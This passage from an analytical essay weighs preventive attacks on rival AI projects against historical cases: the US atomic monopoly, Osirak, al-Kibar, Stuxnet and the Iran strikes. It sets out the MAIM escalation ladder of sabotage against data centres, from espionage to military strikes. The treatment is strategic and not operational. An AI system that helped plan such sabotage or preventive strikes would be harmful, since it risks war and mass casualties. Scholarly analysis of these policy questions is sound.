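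The Red Army may also have been weaker than it looked. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in 1982 that only about a third of the famous 175 Soviet divisions were at full strength, and that much of the army was busy with occupation and reconstruction. If he is right, the conquest of Western Europe was less certain than the planners thought, but American leaders in 1949 could hardly have risked their allies' safety on that possibility.

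### How long would the monopoly last?

Planning a preventive attack requires an estimate of when the rival will have the bomb, and forecasts for the Soviet Union varied widely. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, wrote in 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Groves thought it might take the Soviet Union twenty years. In January 1947, as Gentile reports, General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, told the National War College that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years.

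By 1948 the official view had settled on a later date for the first Soviet bomb. In July the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) judged that the Soviet Union might have one by the middle of 1950 at the earliest, and most probably by the middle of 1953. The war plan Bushwacker, presented that year, was written for a war in 1952 and assumed that the enemy would still have no atomic weapons. Battle reports that the National Security Council's paper NSC 20/4, from November, estimated that Soviet atomic, biological and chemical forces could match the West's by 1955.

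The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up the radioactive dust within days, and Truman announced the news in September. In July 1948, the CIA had estimated that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was five years away. The American monopoly ended less than fourteen months after that estimate, well before even the earliest date the agency had thought possible.

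Bush and Conant had predicted the date of the Soviet bomb almost correctly, counting from the first American one. But a president in 1948 could not have known that their estimate was better than those of his own intelligence service or of Groves, who had overseen the building of the American bomb. On the official forecast, it would have been sensible to plan to build up a decisive force for three years and then strike, but the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by then.

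### The balance from 1950 to 1954

The American advantage outlasted the monopoly, and in some ways it had hardly begun when the monopoly ended. *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), the air force's official history, dates the decision to create a powerful atomic striking force to the end of 1947. Tight budgets then held the force back until funding increased with the Korean War.

By the official American figures and outside figures for the Soviet Union in the table, the United States had about 60 bombs for every Soviet bomb in 1950 and about 11 in 1954. The ratio fell, but the American surplus grew from 294 bombs to 1,553, and the average American bomb became about six times as powerful. By early 1952, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO's commander in Europe had been assigned 80 atomic weapons, more than the whole American stock of 1948.

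Marc Trachtenberg argues that the balance swung strongly towards the United States as it rearmed, and the numbers support him. So in purely military terms, the best moment for an American attack probably came after the monopoly ended. In 1948 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate, but the United States could not have won quickly. By 1953 the United States could do far more damage, but the Soviet Union might have had around 120 bombs, and its aircraft could easily reach European cities. The period the advocates had pictured, when the United States was both strong enough to win and safe from atomic retaliation, may never have existed.

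Eisenhower faced the question of preventive war at the more favorable moment. In 1953 he ordered a broad strategy review called Solarium. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one of its options involved preventive war. He reportedly said, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

### Could the United States have won anyway?

Some airmen of the 1940s thought a war could be over in days. Battle describes their belief that well-chosen strikes on industry and government could "kill a nation". The Harmon report makes that hard to believe, at least for 1949. But a more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on a quick victory.

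Harmon and colleagues examined only the first month. According to the Department of Energy, the United States built 123 bombs in 1949 and 264 in 1950, in factories that Soviet aircraft could barely threaten. Soviet refineries would have been in ruins. Gentile thinks the report supports the idea that striking first and hard was a credible way to fight. Such a war would have been long and terrible, like the Second World War, and the United States might well have won it too. If the alternative was a war in the 1960s with thousands of hydrogen bombs, even many millions of deaths around 1950 could have been the smaller loss.

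Suppose an early war would kill *E* people and a later nuclear war would kill *N*. Let *a* be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and *b* the chance of it if the United States fights early. Fighting early then causes fewer expected deaths if *E* < (*a* − *b*)*N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that an early war kills 20 million people and a later one 400 million. Counting only expected deaths, the early war is worth fighting if it lowers the chance of the later one by more than five percentage points. If it lowers that chance from 10% (*a*) to 2% (*b*), the advocates are right by this measure, but if *b* is 6%, the reduction is only four points and they are wrong.

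The advocates focused on *a* and said very little about *b*, which could not have been close to zero. The planned attack would have missed the Soviet atomic sites, and Soviet scientists would still have known how to build a bomb. To keep *b* low, the United States would have had to occupy or police an enormous hostile country for decades. It would also have had to stop every other country that wanted a bomb, including allies such as Britain, which tested one in 1952. The formula also treats 20 million certain deaths as equivalent to a 5% risk of 400 million, and many people would object to killing the first group to reduce a risk to the second.

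The argument for an early war wasn't absurd, but it depended on small differences between probabilities that nobody could estimate, while the war itself was certain to do enormous harm.

### What the long peace doesn't prove

Truman and Eisenhower refused to attack the Soviet Union, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. That outcome does not settle the dispute, because they may have taken a large risk and been lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of forty years, there would have been a 67% chance of avoiding one for the whole period, despite a cumulative risk of about one in three.

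The peace that followed is some evidence that refusing to strike was right, but it is limited. Suppose that somebody in 1950 thought it equally likely that the coming decades were fairly safe, with a 10% chance of nuclear war, or very dangerous, with a 50% chance. Forty years without such a war should raise their confidence in the safe view from 50% to only about 64%, leaving about a 36% chance that the dangerous view was right. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The peace may be even weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because a nuclear war would have left far fewer people to conclude that refusal had been a mistake.

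The peace is strong evidence against the claim, made by Anderson and others, that the Soviet leaders would attack as soon as they were strong enough. They became strong enough by any standard, and for decades they did not attack. Perhaps only fear of retaliation stopped them, but in that case a strong defence was enough, which the advocates had denied. The peace does not refute the advocates' weaker claim that two nuclear powers might stumble into a catastrophe.

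Nobody knows whether an American attack in 1949 would have led to a bitter five-year war or to the collapse of the Soviet government within a year. A historian who condemns the idea because of how the Cold War ended is therefore comparing a known result with an imagined one.

### What carries over to AI

The first lesson seems to be that an AI leader's advantage would be too small to prevail over its rivals. The United States had a complete monopoly on the bomb for four years and still lacked the means to settle its conflict with the Soviet Union. An AI leader would be in a weaker position, with a lead of months over rivals that had models of their own.

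The American experience doesn't transfer directly to AI, because the main constraint on the United States was manufacturing. It knew how to make a bomb but had made only thirteen by 1947, and it had few aircraft to carry them and few people who could assemble them. By contrast, once a developer has trained an AI model, it can immediately run as many copies as its chips allow. An AI leader might therefore get much more use out of four months than Truman's air force got out of four years, at least for attacks through computer networks. The American example is better evidence about the parts of a conflict that still need factories, transport and soldiers.

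The ease of copying also helps the follower. Soviet spies obtained the American design for a plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of it. The Soviet Union still needed four years, mostly because it had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Theft could save an AI follower much more of the work, nearly all of it apart from the hardware.

Estimates of an AI lead are likely to be worse than estimates of the atomic lead were in the 1940s. Bombs can be counted, yet American planners overestimated their own supply by a factor of more than twenty because nobody would tell them the number. No comparable number exists for AI. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning a campaign, and its developer may learn only later what it can do. The follower's progress is also hard to judge. Aircraft can collect radioactive dust from the atmosphere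 after a nuclear test, but a successful training run leaves no comparable trace. Forecasts of a rival's progress are therefore unlikely to be better than the CIA's were.

On the other hand, a rival's AI sites may be easier to find than Soviet atomic sites were. The Harmon committee couldn't say where to aim the bombs reserved for the Soviet atomic programme, whereas today's large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and because they use as much electricity as a town. An AI leader would probably know where its rival's main computers were, but it would not know where the rival kept its backup copies, which fit in a suitcase.

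The biggest difference from an AI lead may be who decides. Matthews, Anderson and Russell could argue for preventive war, but only the president could order the use of atomic bombs. They had to persuade him, and he was free to refuse and could hear from the State Department, the army and his allies before deciding. A company that leads in AI owns the systems it would attack with. Managers who shared Anderson's beliefs could act on them without asking anybody, until their own government found out.

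## Have attacks on rival weapons programmes stopped them?

The United States never attacked the Soviet bomb project, but other states have attacked nuclear programmes, usually with a few aircraft or saboteurs and without trying to conquer the country. These cases come closest to testing how a limited strike affects a determined rival.

### What the list of cases shows

The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps began collecting cases in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) describes their list, which covers all strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941 and every known case in which a state seriously considered a strike but held back. They needed the cases of restraint to find out what makes an attack likely.

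*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) uses statistical analysis covering the years up to 2000. It finds that a state is much more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or consider doing so, if the two have a history of violent conflict or the other has an authoritarian government. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers. In 2020, other researchers reran the analysis from the journal version, published under the same title (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010), and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This confirms the calculations, but not how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified their cases.

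Fear of the consequences has nevertheless stopped particular attacks. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. American officials decided against bombing Chinese and North Korean plants partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe.

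Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that some attacks hindered the target's weapons programme. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime raids achieved less, because bombers missed or their planners didn't know where the important plants were. But the study covers only 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, several of them on the same sites, and by their count only two took place in peacetime. Even if peacetime strikes worked only 40% of the time, there would be a 16% chance that the first two would both work.

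On a cruder comparison, attacks seem to have worked. In the cases Fuhrmann lists, attackers damaged nuclear sites in Iraq, Iran and Syria, and a plant in Norway that supplied Germany's programme. As far as anyone knows, none of these four programmes has produced a bomb. Other states seriously considered attacking the programmes of China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa but did not damage them, and all six countries have built nuclear weapons.

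But the two groups differed in other ways. Germany and Iraq lost wars, and their enemies or international inspectors then dismantled what remained of their programmes. Attackers have also chosen easier targets. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that attackers struck enemies suspected of developing a nuclear option, not those about to acquire weapons. The programmes they left alone were often further along and would probably have been harder to stop.

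### Osirak

Iraq wanted to buy a reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but agreed in the mid-1970s to supply a research reactor, Osirak, that was much less suited to making plutonium. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started running.

Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without the attack on the Osiraq reactor, Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs". Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column of the table shows how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kg, the least that a very sophisticated bomb requires.

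| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | about 10 weeks |

The figures apply only if nobody noticed the plutonium being made, which is doubtful. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there continuously, and France could have stopped supplying fuel. Reiter therefore doubts that the raid removed a practical way to get the bomb.

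Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have opened a better route to a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, though it also forced Iraq to turn to uranium enrichment, a slower and more difficult route. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a bomb. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the destruction of Osirak while the new work went on elsewhere.

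Reiter and Braut-Hegghammer disagree about what Iraq was doing before the raid. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating. Better evidence comes from Bennett Ramberg, a former State Department official, who reports in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. But Braut-Hegghammer found the effort of those years "directionless and disorganized". So Saddam probably wanted a bomb before the raid but only organised a serious attempt to build one afterwards.

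Tamsett argues that the raid worked, since Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, when it fought the United States over Kuwait. Iraq had run into supply and engineering problems with enrichment that it couldn't solve in time. Reiter replies that Iraq would have lacked a bomb in 1991 anyway, because its scientists had not yet learned to build the explosive lenses and other parts that any design needs. By then they had a working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Jafar expected to have enough centrifuges by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq could have had material for two bombs by 1995.

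The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* quotes Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, as writing that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed" after Israel bombed them. That is hard to reconcile with the size of Iraq's programme after the bombing, when it employed 7,000 scientists.

Even a short delay could have been very valuable, however. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, find that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter Israel from using its own, so that he could fight a bloody conventional war against it. If the raid postponed that war until Saddam had lost the means to fight it, Begin was right to act, even though he misjudged the reactor. But the programme finally ended because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which led to his defeat and to intrusive inspections, and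 nobody in Israel could have planned on that in 1981.

Suppose that a programme needs *W* more years at its present pace, that an attack destroys *D* years of work, and that the target responds by working *m* times as fast. It will then finish after (*W* + *D*)/*m* years instead of *W*, so the attack brings the weapon closer if *m* is greater than 1 + *D*/*W*. If Iraq was fifteen years from a bomb and the raid set it back five, working a third faster would have cancelled the whole delay. Iraq's pace certainly didn't rise in proportion to its staff, and Braut-Hegghammer describes the later programme as grossly inefficient, but a small increase would have been enough to offset the delay.

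By the same formula, if an attack set back an AI rival four months behind the leader by a year, the rival would have to work four times as fast to catch up with its old schedule. Anger alone is unlikely to achieve that. If it could restore its machines and models within a month, working 25% faster would be enough. The outcome would depend mostly on how long it needs to rebuild.

### Syria's silence

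In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help at a desert site called al-Kibar. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. George W. Bush thought the air force could easily destroy the reactor, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". But Fuhrmann reports that few leaders condemned the attack and that Syria did not openly retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about it.

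This outcome was possible because the reactor was the only important facility, it wasn't running yet, and Syria lacked the scientific capacity to replace it without foreign help. Secrecy probably mattered too. Syria had never admitted to building a reactor, so it could hardly protest its destruction. Israel didn't confirm the strike until 2018, which allowed Syria's president to avoid responding without being publicly humiliated.

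Bush's fear of blowback turned out to be exaggerated, which could give an AI leader some encouragement. But the case is evidence for attacking secret projects that a government would rather disown. A large AI company's data centres are well known, so its government would find it much harder to pretend that an attack on them hadn't happened.

### Stuxnet

The computer worm Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the kind of attack that would most tempt a leader with a short lead. It infected controllers at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, although neither has admitted responsibility.

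In 2010 the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who worked out what the worm was for, thought it had set Iran's programme back by two years, but Ramberg, in his article for the Arms Control Association, thinks cyberattacks on the centrifuges delayed it by only months.

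The lower estimate looks more plausible. If 1,000 machines out of 9,000 stood idle for six months, Iran would lose about twenty days of the whole plant's work, assuming that all 9,000 would otherwise have been running. Iran also lost time looking for the cause and may have run its other machines more cautiously, but its output of enriched uranium continued to rise in 2010. Once researchers had identified the worm that year, Iran could clean its computers.

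Delaying a decades-long nuclear programme by a few months achieves little. The same delay to a rival could double an AI leader's short lead, so a cyberattack might help the leader more than Stuxnet helped the governments behind it. However, AI developers already employ many people who are good at finding software faults, and they can restore a model from a copy, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges.

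### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps expected an attack on Iran's nuclear programme to achieve little, because Iran had spread the programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had the expertise to rebuild. They also thought an attack less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. That changed in 2024, when Iran and Israel exchanged direct missile and air strikes. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later.

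President Trump said that the American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment plants. In a preliminary assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar, and then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons.

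Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. The war's first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's retaliation has hit commercial data centres in the region. In November the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out any inspection of the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's conditions are met.

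The attacks have left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme than they did before. They left the country in late June 2025 for their own safety. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that Iran was denying them access to undamaged sites as well as damaged ones. The exception is the power station at Bushehr. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* adds that the agency's board had referred Iran to the Council in September, for the first time in twenty years.

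Nobody outside Iran can say how much of its enriched uranium remains or where it is, and this is the most important unknown. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) gives the IAEA's last estimate as 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, as of 13 June 2025. That would be enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment, and most of the enrichment work is already done. Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or condition. Diplomats suspect that it is in a network of tunnels.

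Libnanews points out that a gap in the inspectors' knowledge does not prove that Iran is hiding a bomb project, and Iran says its aims are peaceful. Grossi also said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. So the strikes have probably kept those plants out of use for more than a year, longer than the first leaked estimate suggested. But a government that wanted to build a bomb in secret would be unlikely to start by rebuilding at sites that satellites watch every day.

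*Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, credits Israel with incapacitating all three programmes. That was premature for Iran, since Israel and the United States attacked it again three months later. CNAS's *What’s Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), published days after the first American strike, warned that the attack might bring about the Iranian bomb it was meant to prevent. About seventeen months later, Iran has no known bomb. This is some evidence that the attack did not quickly backfire, but Iraq's secret programme stayed hidden for much longer than that.

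### When a strike delays and when it backfires

In a paper for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the result depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state that can already produce its own bomb material will rebuild faster, has invested more, and may conclude that it needs a deterrent against further attacks. Results for states in between are mixed. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and the cases fit it loosely. Syria gave up, while Iraq continued in secret and came close to building a bomb. Iran, the most advanced of the three, has lost its main plants but may still have the uranium and certainly has people who know how to enrich it.

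A strike is most likely to work when the threat is still distant, which is also when it is hardest to justify. An AI leader that strikes a rival a few months behind would be acting late. Such a rival resembles Iran much more than Syria, because it has capable engineers, several sites and a working knowledge of nearly everything the leader has done.

The rival might still share one weakness with Iraq, which depended on France for its reactor and fuel. France declined to rebuild Osirak after the raid, which contributed to whatever delay there was. A rival that depends on foreign chips could be cut off in the same way, but its suppliers can do that without an attack, and an attack would give the rival a strong reason to make its own chips.

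Air attacks have also seldom destroyed an entire weapons programme. In the Second World War, British commandos failed to destroy the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear project with heavy water. Allied bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water that the Germans were trying to move out. In Iraq, American bombers missed secret plants in 1991, and inspectors later had to find and dismantle them. Ramberg concludes that a state that begins such attacks must be ready to repeat them unless the target gives up or lets inspectors in. No agency has the right to inspect AI laboratories as the IAEA inspects reactors.

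Nearly all the targets lacked nuclear weapons, which is the condition that matters most for a contest between the United States and China. Iraq, Syria and Iran could retaliate, but they couldn't destroy the attacker's cities. Fuhrmann mentions plans to attack countries that could. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but held back. The only attack he lists on such a country came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme. Israel did not retaliate, but the missiles had landed nowhere near the reactor, and the United States was pressing Israel to stay out of the war.

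## How would rivals answer an attack on their AI projects?

A government with nuclear weapons and good programmers can respond to an attack on its AI projects more forcefully than Syria did to the loss of its reactor. It can rebuild and attack the leader's projects in return, and it might attack first if it sees the leader pulling ahead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case that rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training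 AI.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In Delaney's summary of the forecast, great powers will forcibly prevent a rival from developing superintelligence alone because they will fear for their security and survival. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that the rival could use superintelligence to subjugate everyone else, or lose control of it and get everyone killed. Sabotage would address both dangers, so a government doesn't have to decide which is more likely. Even a leader with peaceful aims could therefore provoke an attack if it looked careless.

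Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the possible measures as a ladder:

- espionage, to learn what the rival is doing
- covert sabotage, by hackers or insiders
- open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
- military attacks on the same targets
- wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI

Each step on the escalation ladder is harder to deny than the one before and more likely to start a war. The three authors think military attacks would probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage by quieter means. They also want the AI powers to make the ladder clear to one another, presumably so that a government can tell a warning from the start of a war.

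Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, each side tolerates the other's weapons and threatens to retaliate only if they are used, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project while it is still being built. Nuclear deterrence works if nobody ever carries out the threat, but a state might have to carry out a MAIM threat several times because a damaged project can start again.

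Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. If they are right, a leader that attacks its rivals' projects could be attacked in return. It may be more vulnerable than they are, because it has more to lose. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that an American project built with parts from existing supply chains could have Chinese "trojan horses" deep inside its data centres. Making those parts at home would take years, and most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan. A rival could therefore have the means to retaliate in place before the leader attacks.

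A narrow lead makes this exposure much worse. A leader that is three years ahead can lose a year to sabotage and still be far in front. If the lead is only four months, any exchange that delays the leader four months more than the rival ends it. Both sides might also fall behind a developer that took no part in the fight. If the leader and its nearest rival each lose a year by attacking each other, a third developer that was six months behind the leader will be six months ahead of it.

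If the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for AI as China, as 80,000 Hours estimates, it would have to lose almost 94% of that power to fall to China's present level. But a company that leads a domestic competitor of similar size by a few months has no such margin in hardware.

### Could rivals carry out the threat?

MAIM can deter a project only if rivals notice the danger in time, are able to stop the project, and are willing to risk a war. Critics have questioned all three conditions.

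Delaney and the forecaster Peter Wildeford doubt that states can see one another's progress well enough. Katzke and Futerman, however, think a state could hardly hide a superintelligence project, because its rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Both views can be right, since these signs reveal a project's existence and rough size, but little about how well its latest model performs. CNAS divides the race into phases according to who has AGI, but acknowledges a similar problem, warning that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither sudden nor observable.

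Seeing buildings clearly might be enough for a rival that only wants to stop anyone from building very large data centres, but it isn't enough to catch a leader at the moment when a four-month lead becomes decisive.

A related objection concerns when a rival should act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence, examined whether MAIM meets the usual conditions for deterrence. Deterrence normally needs a line that each state knows it must not cross, and rivals must be able to see a state crossing it in time to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, replying to critics, focus on what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors. A government could then watch for one development instead of judging AI progress in general.

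This narrows the problem but doesn't remove it. A company can hand over its research one task at a time, so there may be no particular day when the change happens. A defender of MAIM could say that this vagueness is useful because a state that doesn't know where the line is will stay well away from it. A cautious state might, but a leader in a close race would lose its lead by doing so, and will be tempted to go as near the line as it dares.

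Vague lines also produce false alarms. Suppose a government reviews its rival's progress every month and has a 2% chance each time of wrongly concluding that the rival has crossed the line. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over three years is 1 − 0.98³⁶, or about 52%. The true figure should be lower, because successive reviews would share many of the same mistakes. The government could reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but if it waits for certainty, it may act too late.

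As noted earlier, a state can harden its data centres or spread them out, and even a very destructive attack might set it back only a few years. Suppose a country's computing power for AI doubles every year. An attack that destroys a fraction *f* of it undoes log₂(1/(1 − *f*)) years of growth, so destroying 90% undoes about 3.3 years. The country's leading project could lose less. If it had been using a fifth of the national total, and the government takes over the surviving tenth and gives it all to that project, the project still has half its old computing power and has lost only one year of growth.

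This assumes that the chip supply survives and that growth resumes immediately. It also counts only computers, so an attack that killed researchers or destroyed every copy of the best model would do more harm. But a government that feared for its survival would probably concentrate what it had left.

Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that sabotage doesn't have to do permanent damage, because rivals can repeat it. That is a fair reply for covert sabotage, but repeatedly bombing a great power is war.

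Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND warn of nuclear escalation. A government that bombed data centres on the territory of a nuclear power would be relying on that power not to retaliate against its cities. This makes the threat hard to believe and so a weak deterrent. Threats of cyberattack are more credible, but developers can recover from cyberattacks most quickly. The most effective attacks under MAIM are therefore the hardest to threaten credibly.

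Even small attacks may draw a large response. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes that the US government treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. The policy would not specify which companies it covered, and the government would meet the first test of it "with decisive force to send a clear message". This might well discourage sabotage, but it could also let a small act of sabotage start a large war, and MAIM is only stable if states mostly tolerate small acts. A leader that adopted the policy would have little basis for objecting if its rivals adopted it too.

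MAIM looks more convincing as a forecast than as a plan. Governments that feared for their independence would probably try to interfere with a rival's project, whether or not the attempt made sense. But that doesn't mean the prospect of interference would stop anyone from building superintelligence, or that a leader could predict how far its rivals would escalate.

### The same beliefs that justify a race

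Katzke and Futerman reach a similar worry by a different route. They don't claim that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. They ask what follows if the people who want the United States to race for it are right that it will. Their argument about war has the following steps:

1. A state races because it believes that the first to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that its rivals believe this too.
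2. Rivals that believe this will see the state's own project as a threat to their survival.
3. States put their survival first, so a rival may prefer the risks of a limited attack now to permanent subjection later.
4. The beliefs that justify the race therefore also make it likely to provoke an attack.

The third step needs some defence, since attacking a nuclear power also threatens the attacker's survival. Katzke and Futerman reply that nuclear retaliation would be uncertain because both sides would want to avoid it. A rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the conflict stayed limited. If the attack only had to destroy enough computing power to end the leader's head start, the risk could seem acceptable. China's official promise never to use nuclear weapons first wouldn't rule out cyberattacks or conventional strikes. Chinese strategists also emphasise "asymmetric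 strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A superintelligence that could disarm China would end that mutual vulnerability.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a state could escape the danger in three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The state might keep its project secret, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely. Or its rivals might not want to fight because they expect to win the race themselves, but that would require a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

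The last case is the most relevant to a leader that is barely ahead. A very close race may protect the leader from attack, because a rival with a good chance of winning would be foolish to risk war. A leader that sets back its rival removes this protection, because the rival then expects to lose the race.

A rival that can steal the leader's research keeps pace and has less need to attack. If the leader improves its security, the rival may fall behind and consider force instead. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security tends to concentrate a project in one place, which makes it easier to destroy in a single attack.

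Whether a rival should attack depends heavily on how likely it thinks the leader is to subjugate it. Let *x* be the chance, in the rival's view, that this will happen if the rival does nothing. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *w* the added chance that sabotage would cause an all-out war. If the rival thinks war and subjugation are equally bad, it should attack when *sx* is greater than *w*. If *s* is 0.4, a rival that puts *x* at 5% because the lead is narrow should attack only if sabotage adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of war, while a rival that puts *x* at 50% should accept up to 20 points.

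So a narrow lead gives rivals little reason to attack, provided the leader leaves them alone. An attack by the leader raises *x*, because it suggests that the leader wants to dominate, or at least thinks AI important enough to fight over. Even a government that had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction would have to ask why the leader had taken such a risk to stop its AI project. The attack may also lower *w*, because once fighting has begun, hitting back may seem to add less risk than hitting first would have.

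This argument has limits. Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single rational actor, and they say they assume their conditions in order to criticise the case for racing. Someone who wants to stay ahead in AI generally, but doesn't expect a decisive advantage from it, doesn't accept those conditions, but also has no good reason for a preventive attack.

Katzke and Futerman use the same method on two other dangers. A system able to overpower every army on earth would be disastrous for its own makers if they lost control of it, and it would have to improve so fast to get that far ahead that they would have little time to work out how to control it. The few people in charge of it would also have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. These dangers make winning less attractive to a leader considering an attack. Even winning could be a catastrophe if its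 rivals respond to the attack by rushing, or if the leader rushes in response to their sabotage.

### What the CNAS report recommended

Newspapers began covering these theoretical arguments in the late summer of 2026. Jacob Stokes, who had worked on national security in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* with CNAS on 27 August. The report assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive. It considers the choices that Washington and Beijing would face before either has it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it, and when both do.

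It makes nine recommendations, none of which is bombing. The closest is the scenario exercise on American intervention against a Chinese AGI project. Others are to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and to create diplomatic channels with allies and with China, with the possible arrival of AGI on the agenda.

The body of the report goes further than that list. TechRadar quotes a passage about trying "to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by physical infiltration or through computer networks. Bombing was the last resort. Stokes thought the US government should examine whether such measures were feasible, including strikes before China had AGI. One worry was that China might overtake the United States through a surprise breakthrough. At an online event on 3 September, he said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would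 need to justify such actions.

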